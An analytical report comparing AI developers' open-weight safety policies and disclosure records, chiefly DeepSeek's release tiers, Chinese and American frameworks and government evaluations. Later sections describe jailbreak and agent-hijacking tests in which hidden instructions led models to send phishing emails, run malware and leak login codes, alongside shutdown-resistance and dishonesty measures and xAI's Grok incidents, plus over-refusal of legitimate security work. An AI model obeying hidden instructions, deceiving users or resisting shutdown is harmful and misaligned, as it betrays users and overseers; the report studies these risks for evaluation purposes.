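2. For the weights, testers switch off those filters and run the tests in all four areas again. In biology the model is still L1, so nothing further is needed there. That result does not offset the L3 in hacking.
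3. Analysts compare the hacking results with the red line. They consider where people could run the model (anywhere, once the weights are out), who might misuse it, and which of its skills would remove the main obstacle to a large attack.
4. They write down how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, how much this release adds to existing risk, and how much it adds together with earlier releases.
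5. If they find an adequate margin below the red line, they record it and the committee may approve the release. The model card must then state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, and give the reasons for publishing.

If they find no such margin, the weights stay private. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists what DeepSeek can do when it judges the remaining risk unacceptable: pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability. Suppose DeepSeek filters hacking material out of the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the retrained model scores 79, which is L2. The presumption against release would no longer apply, but DeepSeek would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

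DeepSeek could also move from L3 to L2 by waiting. If an American company launched a closed model that scored 90, the original model's 84 would fall below the closed frontier, even though the model would be no safer. Closed models improve quickly, so the wait might be short.

### What the tiers measure well and badly

Ranking a model against its rivals lets DeepSeek decide which models need a closer look without first knowing exactly how much hacking skill is too much. The policy also guards better than OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss did against a series of releases that are each slightly more dangerous than the last. A model that matches or passes the best open one must go through a red-line analysis, so the comparison alone is not enough to justify releasing a model that advances the open frontier.

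DeepSeek rates a model L1 if it adds little to what people can already download, even if the model is harmful. The L1 threshold can therefore rise when another company releases a stronger open model. If the strongest open model scores 75 for hacking and a company with no framework releases one that scores 85, a new DeepSeek model that scores 84 would be L1 and no longer need a red-line analysis. This is a realistic worry, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is already good at cyberattacks, and a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1 in that category.

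The tiers, which 观察者网 describes as a comparison of benchmark performance, fit loss of control less well than hacking. Models can be ranked by hacking skill, but their willingness to resist shutdown need not rise with ability, so a mediocre model might resist more often than the leading ones. DeepSeek's testers would catch this when they ask about the model's tendencies, but it is unclear how a bad tendency would change the model's tier.

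### What the policy leaves to judgement

DeepSeek sets no numerical limits. Its experts decide which tests count, which models belong in the reference groups and how wide the safety margin must be. DeepSeek records the margin internally, and *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that the company does not promise to publish the full analysis for its most capable models. Outsiders will get the conclusion and the reasons in the model card, which may be enough to spot a careless decision but not to check a close one.

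Most or all of the committee's members work for DeepSeek, some of them on the teams that build and sell the models. The policy keeps the people who evaluate a model organisationally separate from those who manage its release, which makes it harder for a product manager to influence the test results. But the committee can still approve a release that the evaluators dislike. 刘 doubts that AI companies will keep voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and 观察者网 also asks whether they will.

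DeepSeek promises to follow public reports and research about its models after their release and to take complaints through a contact address. Its licence and terms of use cover the four kinds of harm.

The policy has no track record. Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro came out about a week before the policy, so it shows that DeepSeek is willing to pay for outside testing but not how it will apply these rules. The first real test will come when a model that DeepSeek badly wants to publish reaches L2 or L3.

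### Where DeepSeek's red lines come from

DeepSeek took its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. The framework covers all advanced general-purpose models, open or closed. Its six stages are identifying a risk, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk and governing the whole process. Besides red lines, it has yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer should increase its precautions, and it places each model in a green, yellow or red zone.

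DeepSeek uses five of the framework's red lines, counting chemical and biological dangers separately as the framework does. It also borrows the three considerations in step 3 above: the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the enabling capability. The L1 to L3 tiers differ in kind from the framework's zones, because an L2 rating shows where a model stands among its competitors, whereas a yellow line indicates danger in the model itself. DeepSeek compares a model with its competitors to decide when to check it for danger, then uses the red lines to judge whether the danger is too great.

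*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, covers only open-weight models. It explains at each stage which parts of Framework 2.0 stop working once a developer gives up control of the weights. Most of the problems are in the yellow zone, where Framework 2.0 relies on checking customers' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people use the model.

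This makes the pair unusually informative. Both documents are Chinese and Concordia AI had a hand in both, so the differences between them come largely from the form of release. The companion keeps the red lines and the six stages, and changes the following:

- A capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model, because more people can misuse it and nobody can step in. If a hosted model needs restrictions at 70 on some scale, an open one might need them at 60. (The framework gives no numbers.)
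- Testers should measure the most that a skilled attacker could get out of the weights, and not just what the published model does.
- Protection has to come mostly from work done before release, especially from filtering the training data.
- Yellow-zone models can go out in stages, to vetted researchers only, or through an API while the developer considers whether to publish the weights.

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who copy published jailbreaks to well-resourced teams comparable to the developer's own. They stress that these groups help one another. An ordinary user cannot retrain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but can download a version that a professional team has stripped of its safeguards and uploaded. A test limited to what an ordinary user could do with the original model would miss this.

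They also consider what they call societal resilience, which DeepSeek did not adopt. It includes software security and screening by companies that make DNA to order. The same model could be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one. The idea is sensible but hard to apply to downloadable weights, because they become available in every country at once, including the least prepared.

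### Where DeepSeek departs from the open-weight framework

DeepSeek's policy opens with five benefits of open weights: faster research, economic innovation, transparency, local control of data, and defences that depend less on any single point of failure. Tse and colleagues list the same five in the same order. Evidently DeepSeek drew on their text, or both drew on an earlier one. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that open-weight developers arrive at similar rules independently.

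Where Chinese and Western frameworks differ, neither is always stricter. Tse and colleagues say developers need to retrain a model for misuse and test the result before releasing it openly, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. As TechNode and 赵 describe it, DeepSeek's guardrail-free test is less demanding because testers remove the filters around the model but leave the model itself unchanged, so its trained refusals may still conceal some of its capabilities.

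DeepSeek is stricter than Tse and colleagues with a model that has just caught up with the closed frontier. It would put such a model in L3 and keep the weights private unless the analysis finds a margin. Tse and colleagues recommend standardised tests and shared safety guidance for a model at that level, though their red lines would still apply. They reserve the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for a model ahead of the closed frontier.

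DeepSeek also covers loss of control, which the open-weight framework leaves out of its list of risks because there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The omission is reasonable in a companion to Framework 2.0, which covers loss of control, but a developer that used the open-weight framework alone would leave that risk uncovered.

### Z.ai and Moonshot

Three of the eight people who wrote the open-weight framework work for Z.ai, but it is closer to general advice for developers than to a company policy. It uses phrases like "we recommend", while DeepSeek's policy describes what the company will do and which of its committees will decide. In July, the Future of Life Institute had asked Z.ai to publish a framework and a governance structure. The November document partly meets the request for a framework.

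Tse and colleagues describe one release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, that followed the staged process the framework recommends for the yellow zone. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more users access and opened the API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from co-authors at Z.ai and does not show what result would have kept the weights private.

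Moonshot's most relevant publication is its account of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which contains some elements of a safety framework: a named risk, a test and a standard for release. But these cover only one risk and one model. A framework would commit Moonshot to do the same for its next model and to state beforehand what result would stop its release.

Moonshot judged K3.1 Pro by how far it was from the best closed models, and DeepSeek's L3 tier begins at the level of those models. Both companies seem to accept that an open-weight model may come close to the best closed models in a dangerous skill but should not match them without further justification. Alibaba and Tencent have also recently announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, according to 观察者网. Several Chinese developers have thus moved in the same direction within a few weeks, possibly in response to the same pressure,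 from the state or from one another.

### Mistral

Mistral, the main European case, had published no safety framework as of June 2026, which weakens the idea that releasing weights leads a company to write a particular kind of framework. The Future of Life Institute criticised Mistral's leaders for downplaying severe risks instead of explaining how they would keep advanced AI under control.

Mistral's argument that customers can add their own controls might justify leaving filters to them, but it is a much weaker reason for having no safety framework. A hospital or bank that downloads a model would struggle to find out whether the weights would help someone make a biological weapon, and has little reason to pay for the tests. Only Mistral can run those tests before release, when the results could still change its decision to release the model.

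The attitude of Mistral's leaders seems to explain more here than the company's country or its choice to release open weights. Like Mistral, DeepSeek publishes its flagship model's weights and argues for the benefits of openness, but it presents its policy as a way to keep those benefits while managing the risks. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, regards the American safety debate as a cover for negligence. A chief executive with that view has little motive, in any country, to write down which results would stop a release.

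### American developers that publish weights

Meta and OpenAI both applied their safety frameworks to open-weight models, as the Muse and gpt-oss releases show. Neither is an ideal comparison for DeepSeek, since each keeps its flagship closed. Nvidia is a better comparison because its strategy is open, and Microsoft also publishes the weights of some models, including Phi.

Nvidia and Microsoft both published frameworks in 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* tracks three capabilities: offensive hacking, advanced autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It rates models from low to critical risk based on how much harm they could enable, not on what competitors have released, so its ratings resemble Meta's and OpenAI's thresholds more than DeepSeek's tiers.

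Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* scores a model from 1 to 5 based on its capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it acts, and models with higher scores get closer review. Intended use is an awkward measure for a company that releases its models' weights, because whoever downloads a Nemotron model decides how to use it, and a bad actor will not use it as Nvidia intended. A framework that starts from the problems of open release, like the one by Concordia AI and Z.ai, would put little emphasis on intended use.

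Nvidia had a framework well before DeepSeek did, which supports the idea that a developer's country predicts whether it publishes one. Nvidia's release strategy also shaped the contents of its framework less than one might expect.

### How well each label now predicts a framework

The new Chinese documents lead to a different result from the July safety grades. The table shows the share of variance explained, calculated as before, when each of the nine companies in that index gets a 1 if it has published a framework and a 0 if it has not. The calculation assumes that Alibaba and Mistral have published nothing since June, and it classifies companies by the flagship that the index graded.

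| Frameworks counted | American or not | Western or Chinese | Closed or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| As of June 2026 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Adding DeepSeek's policy | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adding DeepSeek's policy and Z.ai's co-written framework | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In June, you could tell whether a company had a framework by whether it was American. Six months later, that label explains about a third of the variation if Z.ai's document is counted generously, and the other two labels explain almost nothing. A random split would explain about 0.13 of the variation on average. The last two columns match in every row because Mistral and Alibaba, the only companies they classify differently, both count as having no framework.

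These figures depend on two documents, one of which may no longer be on its publisher's website. A 12-page summary also counts the same as a long framework revised over years. Still, two publications were enough to cut the national difference by nearly two thirds, so it probably reflected timing more than settled habit. Legal deadlines also gave American companies a reason to publish earlier.

### Which features follow release strategy and which follow country

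The contents of a company's framework are more informative than whether it has one. The next table compares the two Chinese documents with the American approaches to open releases.

| Feature | DeepSeek | Concordia AI and Z.ai | Meta | OpenAI, for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for open releases | Separate approval | The subject of the whole framework | Different tests from a closed release | Extra tests, same threshold |
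| Retraining the model for misuse | Absent from TechNode's and 赵's accounts | Necessary before release | Required before release | Done before release |
| Role of existing models | They set the tier | They set how intensive the testing is | Reported for comparison | Part of the case for release |
| What counts as too dangerous | Red lines from Framework 2.0 | The same red lines | Meta's own thresholds | OpenAI's own "High" threshold |

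The first row is the best evidence that release strategy predicts safety practice. Meta and DeepSeek work under different laws and wrote their documents about half a year apart, yet both concluded that approval of a hosted model should not carry over to its weights. A company that only sells access, as Anthropic does, does not face this decision. Open release probably also explains the emphasis on existing models, because a developer that cannot protect a model after publishing it has a strong interest in showing that the model adds little to what is already available.

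Neither a developer's country nor its choice to release open weights predicts whether it tests models by retraining them. Meta and OpenAI do, and Z.ai co-wrote a framework that calls for it, so support for the test isn't limited to American developers. If DeepSeek's policy lacks it, two open-weight developers in the same country disagree about the most important test for an open model. Researchers also share ideas across borders. Stephen Casper, whose team reviewed open-weight developers' safeguards, gave Tse and colleagues feedback on their framework, and they discussed it at workshops in Paris and Shanghai.

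Developers differ by country most clearly in what they borrowed and how they organised decisions. Both Chinese documents take their red lines from the same Chinese framework, and Concordia AI is connected with all three texts, so its involvement may explain much of what looks like a national style. DeepSeek's ethics committee has a more official origin, since China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology also require such committees to have at least seven members. In the United States, OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute criticises the company for letting its leaders overrule the group.

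That criticism would also apply to DeepSeek, whose managers sit on the committee. The institute found that the American frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. DeepSeek's policy names the body that decides but has no numerical limits and makes the committee's use of outside experts optional. American companies have also made their promises more dependent on their rivals. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some citing competitors' actions. DeepSeek's policy depended on competitors from the start, because their models determine its tiers.

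## Do closed developers always disclose more?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish so much more about safety than other companies that they raise the average of any group they belong to. If keeping weights private makes a company disclose more, closed developers outside those three should also publish more than their open-weight rivals. The best companies to test this on are ByteDance and Baidu in China and xAI in the United States.

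Closed developers could plausibly disclose more or less than open-weight developers. A company that runs its own service gets the blame when the service causes harm, and its business customers may ask for evidence of testing. But a closed developer has more trade secrets to protect. Many open-weight developers already publish a technical report with each major model, so adding a page of safety results takes little extra work.

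### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, which includes a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%). The developer had published the result by launch day for only nine models (1.1%). These figures come from *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), China Economic Review's summary of a Reuters story about the report.

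Antipov (2026) explains in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* that SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities in an identifiable version of a model as results. A general promise to develop AI responsibly would not qualify. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. That leaves 13 in neither category, perhaps because their developers discussed safety without giving results for a particular model.

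Sixteen of the 31 results came out after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The reported figures do not give the timing of six others. A late result can still be thorough. DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, but this was about eight months after it released the weights, too late for the results to affect that decision.

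Few of the published results covered the most severe dangers. Antipov reports that only four of the nine results available at launch described behavioural safety, meaning how a model responds to users. Only three documents included tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of this kind. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering and are improving faster than other types, but 93% of them had no published result.

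### Large companies and start-ups

Four of the nine developers are large technology companies and five are start-ups. The start-ups published results more than three times as often.

| Group | Developers | Releases | Releases with a safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| Start-ups | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Z.ai | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
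| All nine | | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The start-ups mostly publish their models' weights, while the large companies include ByteDance, whose flagship models are closed, and Baidu, whose flagships were closed until mid-2025. The gap is therefore evidence against the idea that closed developers disclose more.

Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a thousand if the 857 releases were independent. They are not, because one manager's decision to publish safety results can affect every model a company releases that year. A single conscientious start-up could account for most of the 20 results.

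The gap is also little help in predicting whether a particular release had a published safety result. Whether the developer was a large company or a start-up explains about 1% of the variance. That figure could not have been high, because nearly every release lacked a published result. Even if all 31 results had come from start-ups, it would have been only about 6%. For a Chinese model from either group, the best guess is that its developer published no safety results for it.

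### Why the comparison is weak evidence about openness

The two groups differ in size, but a developer's size is a poor proxy for whether it releases its weights. Alibaba and Tencent both count as large, yet both publish weights, and Alibaba is one of the most prolific publishers of them in the world. Moonshot, one of the start-ups, kept its main models closed until it released Kimi K2 in July 2025.

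Alibaba alone could change the result. Suppose it made 360 of the large companies' 540 releases and published none of their 11 results. The other three companies would have 11 results for 180 releases, or 6.1%, almost the same rate as the start-ups. If Alibaba had published all 11, the other three would have published none. The totals for the two groups are consistent with both cases, so they cannot show how often the more closed of the large companies disclose.

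Another problem is that counting every variant as a release probably makes open developers look less forthcoming than they are. A company that publishes a thorough safety report on its flagship model and releases nothing else scores 100%. If it also released nine smaller or specialised versions without separate results, it would score 10%. Open-weight developers often publish many versions so that people can choose one that fits their hardware. When Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5, for example, the family had ten models. Correcting for this could raise the start-ups' rate, but it could also raise Alibaba's, so the gap between the groups might widen or narrow.

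A model's release date also affects how much a missing safety report matters. Hardly any company published dangerous-capability tests in 2021, and some early Chinese models were modest adaptations of other people's work. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many Chinese developers initially built on Meta's Llama. A missing report on a small derivative from 2023 is much less worrying than a missing report on a leading model from 2026. The 93% figure for reasoning models is more troubling than the overall figure because developers released almost all of these models after late 2024, when safety reports were already common among the leading American companies.

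The sample was also entirely Chinese. It would be unfair to compare 3.6% with the share of American flagships that have a safety report, because American companies also release minor variants without separate tests. Counting American releases by the same rules might well give a higher figure, but probably one far below 100%.

### Tests that nobody outside can see

SemiAnalysis counted published results, but as China Economic Review points out, companies could have run tests in private. DeepSeek reportedly did so before it had a public safety policy.

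Other tests take place outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. It invited Chinese companies to register their models for assessment in June and July 2026, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results. But the academy mostly reports results without naming the models. A company could do well and still get no credit in SemiAnalysis's count, because nobody could match the result to a release.

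A common attitude to safety among Chinese developers may explain why both groups disclosed so little. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, concludes that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority in its own right. A company with that attitude has little reason to publish its tests unless a rule requires it, whether its models are open or closed. This supports the explanation based on country, although the cause would be more what regulators ask for than any trait of Chinese engineers or managers.

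### ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent

ByteDance is the nearest Chinese counterpart to OpenAI, with closed flagships and some open models. It can see how people misuse its service, so it probably knows a good deal about its models' failures, but it seems to publish little of that knowledge as test results. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent together published results for 11 releases in more than five years, so ByteDance accounts for at most 11.

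ByteDance's practice may be changing. In October 2026, a month after SemiAnalysis's count ended, Wagner and Lindblad reported in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the company had a new safety department. The department could lead ByteDance to run more tests without publishing more of them, so its effect on disclosure will be clear only when the next Doubao flagship comes out.

Baidu is in principle a better test because it changed its release strategy. It released the Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025 with a technical report that mainly covers the models' design, training and performance. In November 2025 it returned to a proprietary launch with Ernie 5.0.

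The totals limit how much Baidu's disclosure could have changed. The four large companies published 11 safety results between them, so a separate result for each of the ten Ernie 4.5 models would account for all but one. It is possible but unlikely that Baidu came close to that. If Baidu published almost nothing about safety before it released its weights, its disclosure also had little room to decline afterward. Its change of strategy therefore does not support the idea that either form of release makes a company more forthcoming.

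Like the start-ups, Tencent publishes weights, but it is closer to ByteDance in size. It also had at most 11 releases with results, but its leaders talk about advanced AI in public. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, "a very plain idea", and that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Developers with such plans would ideally publish tests of whether people could keep control of the resulting systems. So far, Chinese developers have rarely published tests even for hacking and biology, which are easier to measure.

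### xAI's late start

xAI is the main American exception to the pattern of closed developers disclosing more. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other AI companies in promising to publish a safety framework. It produced a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, said that a revised version would follow within three months, and missed that deadline.

In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4, then one of the most capable models in the world, without publishing any safety results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for this. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI tested the model and kept the findings private, as some Chinese developers may also do.

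On August 20, 2025, xAI published a finished *Risk Management Framework* and a model card for Grok 4. The card came out 42 days after launch, which was also the median delay for Chinese safety results published after launch. Under SemiAnalysis's rules, Grok 4 would have counted as having a safety result, but not one published at launch.

The table gives xAI's record for some of its main releases in 2025.

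| Model | Form of release | Date | Published safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Closed | February 17 | None at launch |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 9 | Model card 42 days later |
| Grok 2.5 | Weights of an older model | August 23 | None with the weights |
| Grok 4 Fast | Closed | September 19 | Model card at launch |
| Grok 4.1 | Closed | November 17 | Model card at launch |

xAI's disclosure therefore improved during the year without any change in how it released its flagships. Outside pressure is a more likely cause, and so is California's SB 53, which the state adopted in September 2025. The December 2025 safety grades captured only part of the improvement, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on November 8, nine days before Grok 4.1 came out.

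### What xAI's framework requires

The 2025 framework sets a numerical limit for both malicious use and loss of control. To be released, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as how to make a chemical weapon. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it states elsewhere.

Numerical limits let outsiders check whether a company has kept to its policy, and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 has none. But xAI's limit on dishonesty is very loose. Grok 4 was dishonest in 43% of cases, and Grok 4.1 still passed with 49% in its reasoning mode. A single honesty test is also a narrow measure of loss of control. It does not check, for example, whether a model would resist shutdown, which Concordia AI tested for DeepSeek.

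xAI reported that Grok 4 outscored human experts on a virology troubleshooting test. The company relied partly on filters in its service to block dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons.

### Incidents on xAI's own service

xAI's public failures happened in products that it fully controlled. In May 2025 Grok began to insert claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. It then published Grok's system prompts for anyone to inspect, which many closed developers do not do.

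On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI launched Grok 4 the next day. The company later apologised and attributed the posts to a code change that had been live for 16 hours.

A more serious incident began in late December 2025, when people on X used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million such images in 11 days. In January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

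In each case, xAI could correct the model's behaviour because it ran the service. It had the same control before the images spread but did not use it. Keeping a model closed gives a company the means to prevent harm, but does not make the company test for that harm beforehand.

### xAI's open weights

xAI has also published the weights of older models, and it disclosed even less about their safety. Grok-1 was a raw model from the end of pretraining, before any training to hold a conversation or refuse requests. The weights of Grok 2.5 came out three days after the new framework and the Grok 4 model card, with instructions for running the model but no safety results.

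This fits the idea that developers disclose more about closed releases, but both models were well behind the frontier when xAI released their weights. The company may have thought that Grok 2.5 added little to what people could already do with better open models. It could have said so and supported the claim with a test or two, as OpenAI had done for gpt-oss earlier the same month.

### How xAI compares with Chinese developers

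xAI still disclosed more about its flagships than most Chinese developers did. The fairest comparison is with Alibaba, whose graded flagship in July 2026 was also closed but came with no published dangerous-capability tests that the reviewers could examine. Openness cannot explain that difference, but country might, partly because of SB 53.

xAI remains reluctant to disclose despite legal pressure. In December 2025 it sued California over another law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the summaries would reveal trade secrets. An open-weight developer can make the same argument about its data, but a closed one has more to lose because its business depends on competitors being unable to reproduce the model.

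xAI does not consistently disclose more than the best open-weight developers in China, since Z.ai outscored it on risk assessment in December 2025. xAI's overall grade in July 2026 was much closer to DeepSeek's than to Anthropic's, although xAI shares a country and a release strategy with Anthropic and neither with DeepSeek.

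## Do open and closed models behave differently when outsiders test them?

Outsiders can put the same requests to every model, whatever its developer has published. Their results still appear to conflict, often because the tests measure different things:

- Refusals as delivered: how often a model declines a dangerous request that a user makes without any tricks. The model is in the form that users get, so a closed model has its provider's filters in front of it and a downloaded one has none.
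- Jailbreak resistance: how often the model still declines when the user tries to get round its refusals, for example by presenting the request as role-play.
- Behaviour after alteration: what the model does once someone has retrained it or stripped out its refusals. Outsiders can usually do this only if they have the weights.

The same models can rank differently on these measurements. A badly trained model behind a strict filter may refuse nearly every dangerous request, and an open model that refuses very reliably may stop doing so after a few minutes of retraining.

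### Concordia AI's comparison of 50 models

Concordia AI, which later assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The platform's first report covered 50 models from 15 developers and four areas of risk: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability benchmarks include exploiting software flaws and correcting laboratory protocols. The safety benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it withstands jailbreaks and how honest it is. A Risk Index reflects both scores, so capable models with poor safeguards get the worst index. A weak model without safeguards can therefore have a similar index to a strong model with good safeguards.

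Concordia AI found that the best models were mostly closed, but that open-weight and closed models overall scored similarly on both capability and safety. The exception was biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower.

The results for individual companies did not divide by country either. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had a low Risk Index in all four areas throughout the year. The index for xAI's Grok, which is also American and closed, rose sharply for loss of control. Among Chinese developers, the index for DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax spiked early in hacking, biology and chemistry and then fell, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. Models were becoming more capable during that year, so the declines probably reflect better safeguards.

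Open and closed models can have the same average safety score even if the best closed models are far ahead. If three of ten closed models score 90 and the other seven score 60, their average is 69. Ten open models that each score 69 would then be "on par", although each is 21 points behind the closed leaders. Concordia AI's jailbreak results suggest a similar pattern. It tried 31 jailbreak methods and scored each model out of 100. About 40% scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60, but only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 throughout.

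A developer could also look careful or careless depending on which benchmark a tester picked. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the requests. On another, only 15% of the models did, and about a third refused fewer than 20%.

### GLM-5.2 refuses malicious questions but completes hacking tasks

SaferAI's 2026 test of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 seems to contradict the finding that open and closed models are equally safe. SaferAI compared it with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind them in hacking and biology, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (biology work that could serve either medicine or weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

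The results conflict partly because Concordia AI's report came out before GLM-5.2 existed and averaged over dozens of models, whereas SaferAI compared one strong open model with two leading closed ones. How testers word their requests probably explains the rest.

The clearest evidence comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two very different tests of whether the model would help with hacking. In one, CAISI sent 30 requests for things like malicious code, sabotage or ways round common defences, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both with and without a jailbreak that CAISI had chosen as the most effective of 30 public ones. The jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

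The other test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark built on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The task has no stated criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns.

GLM-5.2 therefore seems to react more to a stated bad purpose than to the task. Its refusal score would be good on a benchmark of openly malicious questions and zero on a set of practical hacking tasks. Both results would be correct, but the second matters more for skilled attackers, who have no reason to state their intent.

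Refusing is also not always safer, since defenders build test attacks to find out which flaws are urgent. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says that some providers give special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. A test that contains only dangerous tasks cannot distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everybody who mentions hacking. To tell them apart, testers would also have to send legitimate requests and count the refusals.

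CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but much more often than the American ones. The test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was right, so some answers may have been useless to an attacker.

### Closed models took the test with their filters on

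For the refusal tests, CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their ordinary services, with filters running, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without filters. The comparison fairly represents what users get, since a person who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filter either. But it is a flawed measure of how well each company trained its model, because the gap in refusals between GLM-5.2 and the American models combines the difference in training with the effect of the American filters.

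The filters may account for much of the difference. To measure how well Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could hack, CAISI used versions with the filters switched off so that they would refuse less. It did not report how often those versions refused dangerous requests, which would have let readers compare the companies' training directly. Z.ai's own service might also have done better than the downloaded model, but CAISI did not test it. CAISI warns that results from the developers' services could differ, especially for safeguards.

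SaferAI's result for Claude Opus 4.7 raises the same question. Anthropic may have trained the model to refuse hacking tasks, a filter may have blocked them, or both. The difference hardly matters to Anthropic's customers, but it matters a great deal for predicting what would happen if Anthropic published the weights, which would not include the filter.

### American government tests of DeepSeek

An earlier CAISI study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones. This comparison is more useful because one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, had open weights. The other three, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, were closed.

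DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek complied with 95% to 100% of requests about phishing, malware and other restricted subjects, while the American models complied with 5% to 12%. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

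Only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open, and comparing it with DeepSeek's model gives a rough estimate of how much of this gap openness could explain. If the 8% is an equal average over the four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the three closed models refused everything. Its compliance rate would then be at least 62 percentage points below that of DeepSeek's model. Openness can't explain that difference, because anyone can download the weights of both models. The developers' countries might explain it, or other differences between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

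The same study tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Unlike in misuse, the user is the victim. On average, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

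Not every Chinese open-weight model is this weak. In the July 2026 assessment, CAISI tried 31 published hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to design attacks for each model and improve them over many rounds. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American ones.

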